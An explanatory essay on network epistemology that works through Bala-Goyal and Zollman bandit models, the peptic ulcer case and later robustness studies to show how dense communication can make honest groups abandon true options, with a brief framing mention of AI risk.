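# How tightly connected communities can converge on error: network models of belief and what they imply about AI risk

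## The basic model of a community that learns together

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all contribute to it, mostly with mathematical models and simulations and sometimes with laboratory experiments. A central question is whether a group of honest, competent people can do worse because they talk to each other so much. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, finds no unequivocal answer even to the simpler question of whether more connections help. This is surprising because, if everybody gathers real evidence and reports it truthfully, more talk gives each person more evidence, which ought to improve their beliefs.

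A close-knit group may firmly believe that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction, or that it has no chance of doing so, and an outsider may wonder how much of that confidence comes from the group's closeness. The models, however, grew out of simpler cases in which people choose between two options and can try them repeatedly.

### Networks and credences

In these models, a network is a set of people (the nodes) and the communication links between them (the edges). People who share a link are neighbours, however far apart they are. Modellers often use a few simple shapes. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. In a ring, or cycle, each person has only two neighbours. In a star, one person at the centre is linked to all the others, who are not linked to each other.

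Six people form fifteen pairs, so a complete network of six has fifteen links. A ring of six has six links and a star has five. A network's density is the share of possible links that exist, which is 1 for the complete network, 0.4 for the ring and a third for the star. The ring and the star have similar densities but very different structures. Everyone in the ring is linked to two people, while the person at the center of the star is linked to all five others, who are linked only to the center.

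Each person also has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in a claim thinks it 70 per cent likely to be true.

### Trying, reporting, updating

Most of this literature rests on a model that the economists Bala and Goyal published in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998) to understand how new technology spreads. In the 1996 working version, *Learning from Neighbors*, they simulated 400 farmers on a square grid, each of whom could see the harvests of the eight surrounding farmers. The old crop did well 50 per cent of the time and the new one 55 per cent, but the farmers knew only that the new crop's rate was either 55 or 45 per cent. Three farmers planted it at the start. One gave up after bad harvests, but clusters of imitators grew around the other two, and by round 200 nearly everyone had switched to the better crop.

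The farmers face a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". They choose repeatedly between options whose success rates they don't know. Trying the doubtful option may mean a worse harvest this year, but the farmers can learn about it only if somebody tries it.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) sets out a simplified form of the model that philosophers of science use. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, but nobody knows which. A could be the established treatment for a disease and B a new one. Each member of the community starts with a random credence that B is the better option. In each round, those with a credence above one half try B n times, and those below one half use A. Everyone tells their neighbours how many successes they had, then updates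 their credence by Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a credence given new evidence. The rounds continue until every member's credence is below one half, or every member's credence is above a threshold near certainty, such as 0.99.

These people are honest and calculate correctly, but they are short-sighted. Each picks the option that looks better for the coming round, and nobody tries B merely for what the trial might teach. They also attend only to their neighbours' results. They draw no conclusion from the fact that a neighbour chose B, although that choice hints at evidence she has had from others. Bala and Goyal imposed these limits to keep the mathematics manageable. Nor does anyone forward a neighbour's figures, so a result reaches people one link away and affects others only through what those people then decide to try. (In a different family of models there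 are no fresh trials at all, and people copy or average one another's opinions.)

### One update, with numbers

Odds make the arithmetic easy. A credence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If B is the better option, a given run of k successes and n − k failures has probability (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is the worse option, the two exponents change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the run changes the odds:

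new odds on B = old odds on B × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The exponent 2k − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Results from several neighbours add together in this exponent, regardless of who got them or in what order.

Suppose e is 0.1, so that B succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time and each surplus success multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. B is the better treatment, but a doctor with credence 0.6 tries it on ten patients and sees only four successes. *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2019) uses this kind of misleading run as its example. The exponent is 8 − 10 = −2, and the factor is 1.5^(−2), about 0.44. Her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67 and her credence from 0.6 to 0.4, so she will go back to A in the next round. She has made no error of reasoning. The chance of four or fewer successes in ten is about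 one in six, so she was not very unlucky either.

If she has a neighbour who reports seven successes in ten, the two runs together make eleven successes and nine failures, her credence rises to 0.77, and she carries on with B. If the neighbour also had four in ten, her credence drops to 0.23. Because B is the better treatment, good runs are more common than bad ones, so the link helps this doctor individually, and any harm from communication must come from its effect on the group.

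### Two mistakes that are not alike

Suppose that B is the worse option but someone has credence 0.99 that it is better. Because of this belief she keeps trying B, and the results give her evidence that she is wrong. With e at 0.1, B produces on average two more failures than successes in every ten trials. A surplus of twelve failures will bring her credence below one half, and she can expect to reach it in about sixty trials, or six rounds of ten.

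Suppose instead that B is the better option, but everyone's credence that it is better is slightly below one half. Everyone then uses A. Because A succeeds half the time whether or not B is better, its results provide no evidence about B. No one's credence changes, so the error is permanent, however slight the initial doubt. The community would keep getting evidence about B only while at least one person's credence was above one half.

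Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers. They put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and the two who think it more likely than not try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of both getting such a result was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds, so once the four have shared both results, their credences are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favour the old treatment, and nobody will try the new one again. If the most confident researcher had known only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment. The group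 stopped testing the better treatment because its members shared their results, even though every report was true and every update correct.

Zollman points out that the loss is permanent for two reasons. The researchers get evidence only from the work they choose to do, and work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. If results on both treatments arrived whatever they chose, later results could still correct the early bad luck. Zollman grants that it is a strong assumption that the old treatment is well understood and that everyone knows a short list of possible success rates for the new one, but he reports similar conclusions from a model that relaxes this.

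Philosophers of science already had a version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, epistemology had long concentrated on individuals in isolation, but in the 1990s Philip Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, asked how a scientific community keeps some members working on theories that look unpromising. They answered that a scientist may back an unlikely theory because being first would bring so much credit if it turned out to be right. Zollman found another answer in the economists' model. Scientists who each pursue the theory they think most promising will still work on different theories for a while, as long as they do not all see the same results. This work led to the finding that groups with fewer links sometimes reach the truth more often, though more slowly, which later writers call the Zollman effect.

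### What holds in any connected network

A network is connected if a chain of links leads from each member to every other. Bala and Goyal proved that in any connected network, all members end up with the same expected payoff. So if one option is better, they eventually all use A or all use B. Agreement in this model is therefore not evidence that the group is right, because its members end up agreeing either way. A finite group always runs some risk of agreeing on the worse option, because every member could have a run of failures long enough to discourage even the most confident.

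For people in a ring, that risk shrinks fast as the ring grows, and in Bala and Goyal's simulations it fell roughly exponentially with the number of members. This happens because people far apart on the ring have no neighbours in common, so their luck is independent, and one stretch of the ring with good early results is enough to keep B in use until the rest adopt it.

Extra links can undo this protection. Bala and Goyal imagine an infinite line of people, each of whom sees the person on either side, and then add a "Royal Family" of five whom everyone can see. Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, each person tries it once per round, and everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and about 0.69. If all five royals fail in the first round, which happens about 1 per cent of the time, everyone on the line sees five failures and at most three successes. A surplus of two failures is enough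 to push all of these credences below 0.5, so infinitely many people abandon B because of five trials. Without the Royal Family, the same population is certain to settle on B.

### Density and insularity

The Royal Family's links run through the entire community, unlike links confined to one part of it. The phrase "tightly connected" blurs this difference because it can mean either that a group is dense, with most members hearing directly from most of the others, or that it is insular, with few links leading outside. A hospital department whose doctors compare notes every day and all correspond with colleagues elsewhere is dense but not insular. A group of ten recluses who each write only to one or two of the others is insular but has few links.

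Bala and Goyal varied how insular groups were while keeping the density of links within them fixed. They simulated twenty people in two groups of ten, with every possible link within each group and between one and a hundred links across the groups. In this version, people didn't know how good either option was. The options were in fact equally good, so neither group would be worse off for settling on a different one from the other. One group began by favouring the first option and the other the second. With all hundred cross-links in place, everyone came to use the same option. With only a few, each group could stay with its initial favourite permanently, and the chance of such a split fell as the number of cross-links increased.

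When one option is better, insularity alone does little lasting harm in this model. Density affects how many people a single run of bad luck reaches at once, and so how likely a group is to give up on B together. Whether the group recovers depends on whether someone outside it still tries B and is linked to a member. Suppose ten people have all abandoned B, with credence 0.1, and one of them hears from an outsider who tests it ten times a round. With e at 0.1 and B the better option, the outsider's results multiply her odds that B is better by 2.25 in a typical round. Her odds start at one to nine, so her credence passes 0.5 after about three rounds. She then tries B herself, and her nine colleagues see her results. Even from a credence of 0.001, she would need only about nine rounds. One link is enough, provided that she takes the outsider's figures at face value and is willing to try B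 while everyone around her stays with A.

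## How dense communication can end a search too early

In Zollman's example, every medical researcher heard every result, and two discouraging results were enough to end work on the better treatment. Comparing the same group in two different networks, with the same starting opinions and the same luck, helps show how much of the damage the links caused.

### Four scientists in two networks

Four scientists are testing option B. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. Their credences that B is better than A are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, so all four try it, on ten patients each. The first scientist has only two successes, and a result that poor or worse happens about once in eighty times. The others have five, six and five, close to the expected six.

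In a complete network, all four see every result. Together they have had 18 successes and 22 failures, and the four extra failures multiply everyone's odds by 1.5^(−4), or about 0.2. Even the highest confidence in B falls from 0.70 to 0.32, so all four switch to A and research on B ends.

If the same four scientists are arranged in a ring, in the order 1-2-3-4-1, the third is linked to the second and the fourth but not to the first. Each of her neighbours reports five successes and five failures, which leaves her odds unchanged, and her own six successes multiply them by 2.25. Her credence rises to about 0.81, and she keeps testing.

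| Scientist | Credence before | Successes in ten | Credence after, complete network | Credence after, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In the ring, only the third scientist is still testing B, but her next results will reach the second and the fourth. If she gets the average result of six successes in ten, the fourth scientist's credence rises to 0.51 and he starts testing B again. If everyone who tests B keeps getting average results, the second scientist resumes a round later. A round after that, the first scientist's credence is back to its starting value of 0.55, and all four are testing B.

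If the third scientist had seen three or fewer successes in her next ten trials, her credence would also have fallen below one half, and the ring would have abandoned B too. The chance of this was about 5 per cent.

If all the links had been cut, the second, third and fourth scientists would have carried on with B, but the first would have dropped to 0.10 and stayed with A for good, because nobody could have told her that she had been unlucky. The group needs few enough links that somebody misses the misleading result, but enough that this person can bring the others back to B.

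### Zollman's first simulations

One worked example cannot show which network is better in general, since someone could pick numbers that favour the complete network. In his 2007 paper, Zollman therefore simulated the model 10,000 times for each network he considered. He compared the ring and the complete network with the wheel, a ring in which one member is also linked to everyone else, like a one-person version of Bala and Goyal's Royal Family. The new treatment was better in every run, and the group succeeded if every member's credence that it was better passed 0.9999.

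*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) gives the settings. The groups had three to ten members, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each person ran 1,000 trials per round. Such a small difference is very hard to detect. A thousand trials of the better treatment produce 501 successes on average, but chance commonly shifts the figure by about 16 in either direction. About 46 per cent of such batches contain fewer than 500 successes, and an honest report of one of these counts as evidence against the better treatment.

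The ring found the better treatment more often than the wheel at every size, and both found it more often than the complete network. When they succeeded, the complete network was by far the fastest and the ring was the slowest. Adding members made complete networks faster but rings and wheels slower, because news has further to travel around a larger ring.

The ring and the complete network are extreme cases, so Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six people, again with 10,000 runs each. Among the six-person networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure of network shape, and less dense networks did better. The only other measure that added significantly to the prediction was the clustering coefficient, which is higher when more of a person's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, and lower values were again better. How unequally the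 links were distributed made no difference. The wheel therefore seems to do worse than the ring because it has more links, not because one person sits at its centre.

The effect is easy to exaggerate. Zollman plotted the success rates of the six-person networks on a scale from only 80 to 90 per cent, so even the worst network found the better treatment in about four runs out of five. He warned against reading much into the absolute figures, because they depend on the success rates chosen for the treatments. He thought the ranking of the three networks was stable, but Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage nearly disappears once the treatments' success rates differ by a few percentage points.

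To see why density hurts, Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-person network with 100 runs of the most reliable six-person network. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Zollman traced this second difference to the information people had already received. In the complete network their credences were closer to one half, so a single poor result was more often enough to make the last tester stop.

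### What the extra reliability costs

Having fewer links slows the spread of accurate results as well as misleading ones. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were missing at most three of the possible links. Zollman found that among six-person networks, a small gain in reliability sometimes required much more time.

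Those figures cover only cases in which the new treatment is better. If it is worse, everyone eventually gives it up whatever the network looks like, so sparse links don't improve reliability and affect only how long some patients keep getting the inferior treatment. A group that must choose its network before it knows whether the new treatment is better has to weigh both possibilities. In a community that tests many new ideas, most of them bad, the slowness of sparse links will hurt far more often than it helps.

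Zollman thought that a sparse network is better when getting the right answer matters more than getting it quickly, and that a dense one is better when speed is essential or people's first estimates are probably close to the truth.

### Stubborn opinions in place of missing links

In Zollman's second model, published in 2010, people know neither option's success rate and learn about whichever one they use. A single number can't describe what a person believes about an option, so each person has a beta distribution for each one, a curve showing how their belief is spread over all the success rates from 0 to 1.

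Two numbers, α and β, determine the shape of the curve and work like a tally of successes and failures. The person's estimate of the success rate is α / (α + β). After s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. If someone starts with α and β both at 4 and then sees eight successes in twelve trials, α becomes 12 and β becomes 8, so her estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

People can still get stuck in this model, even though using either option now provides evidence about it. Zollman gives the example of a person who thinks that the first option works 25 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. She is right about the second, but the first actually works 80 per cent of the time. She uses the second, gets the results she expected, and so never tests her mistaken belief about the first.

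According to Rosenstock and colleagues, Zollman drew each α and β at random between 0 and 4 and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds. The two success rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point, as before. The ring again did best and the complete network worst. Among all networks of up to six people, the denser ones did worse on average.

Starting values of 4 or less represent very weak opinions, which a single round of 1,000 trials overrides. Karl Popper had argued that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism, because the struggle between theories is serious only if old theories have defenders. Zollman tested this idea by allowing much higher starting values for α and β. A scientist who starts with both at 40 has the same estimate of 0.5 as one who starts with both at 4, but the same eight successes in twelve trials move her estimate only to 0.52.

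In groups of seven, raising the maximum starting value to 1,000 made little difference. At around 3,000, the ring, the wheel and the complete network performed about equally well. Beyond that their order reversed, and with very stubborn members the complete network was by far the best. Stubbornness now kept the group from settling too early, as missing links had before. An unlucky batch of results still reached everybody at once, but some members were not persuaded by it, so the group continued to test different options while the evidence built up.

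The ring became less reliable because its members now had both reasons not to change. Suppose a scientist starts out as if she had seen the better option succeed 2,000 times and fail 6,000 times. It actually works 50 per cent of the time, and the option she uses, which she knows well, works 49.9 per cent of the time. Luck aside, she needs to see about two million trials of the better option before she will prefer it. Six colleagues who all use it and report to her can supply those in about 330 rounds. A single neighbour needs about 2,000 rounds, and in a ring that neighbour may have taken just as long to switch to the better option himself.

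Many of the groups that failed in this way were still divided when Zollman stopped the simulation after 10,000 rounds, and had not agreed on the worse option. He counted this as failure because 10,000 rounds of experiments is already far more than a real community could hope for. Either sparse links or stubborn members can protect a group from giving up too early, but a group with both may keep disagreeing long after the evidence could have settled the matter.

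### Transient diversity

The successful groups shared what Zollman called transient diversity, a spread of opinions or methods that lasts long enough for people to test the better option and then gives way to agreement. Diversity ends too soon in the complete network of open-minded scientists and lasts too long in the ring of stubborn ones.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern outside Zollman's model. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated ways of improving a team's solutions work by keeping its members' approaches diverse for a while. These include people's reluctance to change what they are doing, errors in passing on information, and sparse networks. Zollman's survey of the field adds some that sound like faults, such as ignoring the results of certain subgroups and confirmation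 bias, which is giving more weight to evidence that fits one's existing beliefs.

A group can't easily replace these faults with an agreement to keep exploring, because exploration is a public good. Whoever tries the less promising option will probably fail and bear the loss, while everyone who hears the result benefits. Each member would therefore rather let someone else try it, so a group of sensible people may explore less than would be best for all of them.

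Zollman's survey cites several laboratory studies that offer some support. People in a network looked for the best of many possible solutions, and limiting what they could see of one another's work sometimes improved the group's result by keeping their attempts more varied. The danger in these tasks is that everyone settles on the first decent solution, whereas in the related bandit problem the danger is that a group drops a good option after bad luck. The experiments therefore support the value of diversity more directly than they support Zollman's particular mechanism.

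Researchers disagree about how much diversity explains a community's efficiency in finding the truth, and *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* leaves open whether it is the decisive factor. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that mechanisms that maintain diversity do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that has already proved successful. For example, a medical community that debates a treatment for ten years after the evidence has settled the question remains diverse, but the delay harms its patients.

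### Bacteria, acid and the stomach ulcer

Zollman's 2010 paper opens with the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others stomach acid. Acid became the standard explanation. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, the dictum "no acid — no ulcer" prevailed for most of the twentieth century, and doctors treated ulcers mainly by neutralising the acid.

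In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported finding no bacteria in their stomach linings. He concluded that earlier sightings had come from contaminated samples. As Zollman tells it, the study convinced almost everyone, and serious work on the bacterial hypothesis stopped until the late 1970s. The few who carried on failed to revive it. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

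The Australian Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall could not persuade other doctors that they caused ulcers, so he drank a solution of them, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, and the two men received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The story fits the model closely. One discouraging report reached everyone, each scientist had good reason to believe it, and the research that could have exposed the mistake stopped. Zollman suggested that the bacterial hypothesis might have won sooner if fewer scientists had read Palmer's paper, or if more scientists had been too stubborn to accept it. If they had been both ill-informed and stubborn, he added, the debate might still be going on.

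Later historical work has undermined this account, beginning with its chronology. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the 162. If almost no one was working on the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer's study, the study cannot be why researchers abandoned it.

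A second search also suggests that Palmer's study did not turn the field away from bacteria. Across the whole PubMed database of medical literature, Radomski and colleagues found ten English-language papers that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria in 1943–1953, and thirteen in 1954–1964. The number of papers on peptic ulcers rose from 2,579 to 3,251, so the share that mentioned bacteria stayed at about 0.4 per cent before and after Palmer's publication. Most of the ten earlier papers were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers. The search leaves out work in other languages, and the citation records for the period are too thin to show how many scientists relied on Palmer. But the claim that his study did turn the field away from bacteria had never had comparable evidence.

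Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons researchers turned away from bacteria. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which encouraged doctors to look for a cause in stress and personality. By 1950 many doctors thought that ulcers had several causes acting together. The bandit model assumes a choice between two rival options, so it does not quite match the choice these scientists believed they faced.

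In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson from Zollman's, arguing that information in this case travelled too little. Palmer had stained his samples with haematoxylin and eosin, which shows the structure of tissue very well but is a poor way to find these bacteria. (Zollman names a different stain, Gram's, with the same drawback.) A silver stain would have revealed them. Freedberg and Barron had pointed this out in a 1940 paper, which Palmer cited. If more of his readers had known about the warning, they would have had reason to discount his result. Šešelja and Straßer grant that their thesis needs further study of the sociology of the field.

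Even if Palmer had been as influential as Zollman supposed, the case would still differ from the model in the kind of error involved. In the model, a discouraging report is bad luck, and more trials of the same kind tend to correct it. But anyone who repeated Palmer's study with the same stain on another thousand people would probably have missed the bacteria again, so a sparse network of scientists using that stain would have been no better off than a dense one. The field needed someone to look in a different way, as Warren did with a silver stain, though according to Zollman it is not clear what led him to choose it.

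## When fewer links help and when they do not

Zollman's first simulations covered only small groups and a tiny difference between the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues tested whether his ranking of the networks holds more widely. They varied group size (4 to 100 people), the number of trials each person runs per round (1 to 6,000) and the success rate of the better treatment (50.1 to 70 per cent). They ran each setting at least 10,000 times and measured the Zollman effect as the ring's success rate minus the complete network's.

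### Where the advantage disappears

With ten people and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5 per cent of the time or more. The table helps explain why. It shows how often a batch of 1,000 trials of the better option produces fewer than 500 successes, and so counts against it, and how much an average batch multiplies the odds that the option is better.

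| Success rate of the better option | Batches with fewer than 500 successes | Effect of an average batch on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | × 1.008 |
| 51% | 25% | × 2.2 |
| 52.5% | 5% | × 150 |

When the better option succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time, an average batch provides almost no evidence, so a group can easily drop that option before enough evidence builds up. At 52.5 per cent, one average batch raises a credence of 0.1 in the better option to about 0.94. Misleading batches are rare, and in a complete network everyone who sees one also sees the good batches that outweigh it, so removing links gives the group almost no extra protection.

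Larger groups also gain less from sparse links, because more people produce more evidence per round. With Zollman's original success rates, groups of 100 people found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs on the complete network and in every run on the ring. The ring took about a hundred times as long, with an average of 1,977 rounds compared with 20 on the complete network.

Running fewer trials per round instead made the ring's advantage larger. A scientist who runs 1,000 trials before reconsidering can recover from poor results in the first hundred. If she reconsiders after every hundred, those results may lead her to stop before running the other 900.

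Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable than the ring. Zollman may therefore be right that the ring is more reliable even where the difference is too small to detect, but a difference that small would rarely justify the ring's slower convergence.

### Should a real community cut its links?

Sparse networks keep their advantage when there are few researchers, little data per round and little difference between the options. Good evidence is scarce in all these situations, so Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to advise scientists to share less of it. They would rather have some scientists keep investigating an option that looks unpromising, or have a field require a minimum amount of data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Either would guard against giving up on an option too early while letting everyone use all the results.

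In a draft from February 2016, Rosenstock and colleagues had gone further and called cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation". They argued that a community can't tell beforehand whether sparse links would help it, because that depends on how far apart the options are, which is what the community is trying to find out. In the published version, they dropped the phrase and said only that the results should somewhat lower our confidence that the effect is common in real communities, since nobody knows which communities the model resembles. The draft's argument is a good one, but it also implies that a community that doesn't know how hard its problem is can't be sure its dense links are harmless.

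### Changing the assumptions

Rosenstock and colleagues mostly changed the numbers in Zollman's model and left its assumptions alone. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, replaced several of the assumptions in his 2010 version. The slides for Frey and Šešelja's talk on this work describe four changes:

- A theory's success rate is no longer fixed. It slowly rises if the theory is true and falls if it is false, as research goes on.
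- Supporters of rival theories criticise one another. When a scientist learns that the rival is doing better than she expected, the exchange improves her own theory if it is true and weakens it if it is false.
- A rival counts as better only if its estimated success rate is higher by a margin of 0.1.
- Scientists switch only after the rival has been ahead for some time, such as ten rounds.

They ran each setting 10,000 times, for up to 100,000 rounds per run, and measured how long the group took to settle on the true theory. Either criticism or caution about switching theories could make a group efficient, and the number of links did not always matter much. A companion paper, Frey and Šešelja's *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, reports that the Zollman effect does not appear even in some typical cases of difficult inquiry.

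This is evidence that the effect depends on Zollman's assumptions, but the results are not fully comparable, because Zollman mainly asked whether a group reaches the truth and Frey and Šešelja asked how soon. They also assume that criticism always pushes theories in the right direction. Because criticism travels along links, this assumption gives well-connected groups an advantage that real criticism may not provide.

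The companion paper also qualifies Zollman's finding that the complete network does best when scientists are very stubborn. Frey and Šešelja write that stubborn groups find the better option in every network if the simulation runs long enough, so the complete network's advantage depends on the round at which Zollman stopped the count.

Other changes to the models make dense networks do better than sparse ones. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members don't care about the truth and only try to win the others over. In that model, better-connected groups were more successful. Šešelja, in *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements*, concludes that the models give conflicting results and that nobody has yet established which kind of inquiry each one represents.

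### When people pass on verdicts instead of results

In Zollman's model, people tell each other exactly how many successes and failures they had, but outside a laboratory they often report only their conclusions. In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2017) simulated groups of 25 people who share only their conclusions about a single true claim. Over 25 steps, each person sometimes gets a result from her own inquiry and sometimes tells a neighbour "true" or "false". The inquiries are right 55 per cent of the time on average in one version and 75 per cent in another.

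A listener weighs each message by how reliable she thinks the speaker is. If she expects him to be right with probability r, she divides her odds that the claim is true by r / (1 − r) when he says "false". If r is 0.75, she divides them by three, and her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If he says "false" twice more without having learned anything new, her credence falls below 0.04. She treats each repetition as a new report, and she trusts him more each time because he agrees with what she now believes.

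In these simulations, adding links made people's beliefs less accurate. Angere and Olsson found that the average rise in credence in the true claim was about five times higher with no communication than with every possible link. They suggest that the cause is a kind of spamming in dense networks. People start with credences scattered around one half, so most may lean the wrong way by chance. In a dense network, everyone then hears the wrong answer repeatedly from many others. Some lose so much trust in their own inquiries that they treat a result in favour of the true claim as evidence against it.

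This failure differs from the one Zollman described. His scientists go wrong because they stop testing the better option. The agents in Angere and Olsson's model never stop inquiring, and they inquire just as much whether or not they use a link. They keep receiving evidence that could correct them, but they have learned to disbelieve it.

Restricting repetition helped, but requiring people to be more certain before they spoke made no difference by itself. Under one rule, a person could repeat a claim to the same neighbour only if she had since become more confident in it, through a new result of her own or a message from someone else. Under a stricter rule, the added confidence had to come from a new result of her own. Adding links never reduced the average accuracy of people's credences under the stricter rule. Under the looser one, three people linked in a circle could still raise one another's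 confidence without new evidence.

Angere and Olsson also recorded how often the majority was right. Even with the rules, it was usually best on this measure for people not to communicate at all. Majority votes are most reliable when voters' errors are independent, and communication makes people more likely to make the same errors. The best network for accurate individual beliefs may therefore differ from the best one for accurate majority votes.

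Angere and Olsson advise scientists to publish less and only when nearly certain. This goes further than the simulation supports, because a scientific paper normally contains evidence that readers can examine, while the simulated messages contain none. The model better fits communities that mostly exchange opinions. It also suggests an alternative to cutting links, which is for people to say whether their opinions come from new evidence.

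### What the public learns from a dense network

The best network for scientists may also be a poor one for outside observers. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) adds an audience to Zollman's 2007 model. The 20 scientists share results only with their neighbours, while 20 citizens see every result. The new theory, B, is correct, but all the citizens initially favour the old one.

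Ferrari and colleagues simulated 10,000 random networks of scientists. Each scientist ran five experiments per round, and the experiments came out in favour of B 55 per cent of the time. They ranked the networks by clustering coefficient. In more clustered networks, a larger share of the scientists ended up favouring B, but the citizens were less likely to.

In the extreme case where scientists never communicate with each other, fewer than half of them end up favouring B, yet the public still comes to favour it. Many of the scientists have bad luck early on, give up on B and never hear anything that would change their minds. But the lucky ones carry on testing B, and because B is correct, their results mostly support it. The citizens see all the results and come round to B. In a complete network, one bad spell can make every scientist stop testing B at once, and then the public gets no more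 evidence about it.

The finding about the scientists need not contradict Zollman's, because the two studies measured different things. Zollman counted the runs in which a connected group agreed on the better option. Ferrari and colleagues averaged the share of scientists who favoured it, and their sample included networks with isolated scientists, who can't recover from bad luck. The difficulty of the problem also matters, as in the other models. When Ferrari and colleagues compared the complete, ring, wheel and isolated networks with ten experiments per round, nearly all the citizens came to favour B in each, even when the experiments were fairly inaccurate.

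The pattern changed when people disbelieved reports from scientists whose credences were far from their own. Both groups then did worse, and the best networks were moderately connected, with a clustering coefficient of about 0.6. This figure is hard to turn into advice about how many links to have. Ferrari and colleagues give the ring a coefficient of 0.5, but under the usual definition it would be 0, because a person's two neighbours in a large ring are not linked to each other.

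The citizens in this model also take account of every experiment and never talk to one another. Real members of the public see a small selection of results, often chosen by journalists, so they would probably benefit less from a sparsely connected scientific community.

### Keeping options open without cutting links

The trouble in the bandit model begins when people stop testing an option, so a group could respond by testing it more. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) models scientists who usually choose whichever option has worked best so far, but try the other with some fixed probability. The worse option always yields 0. The better one yields 1 on average, but its payoff varies so widely (standard deviation 9) that the average of 50 tries falls below 0 about one time in five.

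Rosenstock and colleagues ran this model with groups of eight. The ring earned more than the complete network when people explored 5 per cent of the time, but less when they explored 35 per cent of the time. When people explore often, nobody abandons an option for good, so extra links bring more evidence without the risk of ending the search. Both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise, either because its average payoff was higher or because its payoff varied less.

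However, someone who already knows which option is better but explores 35 per cent of the time will use the worse one in more than a third of rounds. In medicine, this means that patients receive the worse treatment. And because exploration is a public good, scientists left to themselves tend to do too little of it. Kummerfeld and Zollman use their simulations to challenge the common view that science works best when nobody interferes with what scientists choose to study.

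Confirmation bias can help a group in some of the ways that fewer links do. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) gave the people in Zollman's 2010 model a tendency to ignore surprising results. As Ferrari and colleagues describe it, each person accepts or rejects a result with a probability that depends on how well it fits what she has seen before. A scientist whose past trials mostly succeeded may disregard a sudden run of failures and keep testing. Gabriel and O'Connor found that a moderate bias often helps the group, but a stronger one can harm it because people also reject evidence that should change their minds.

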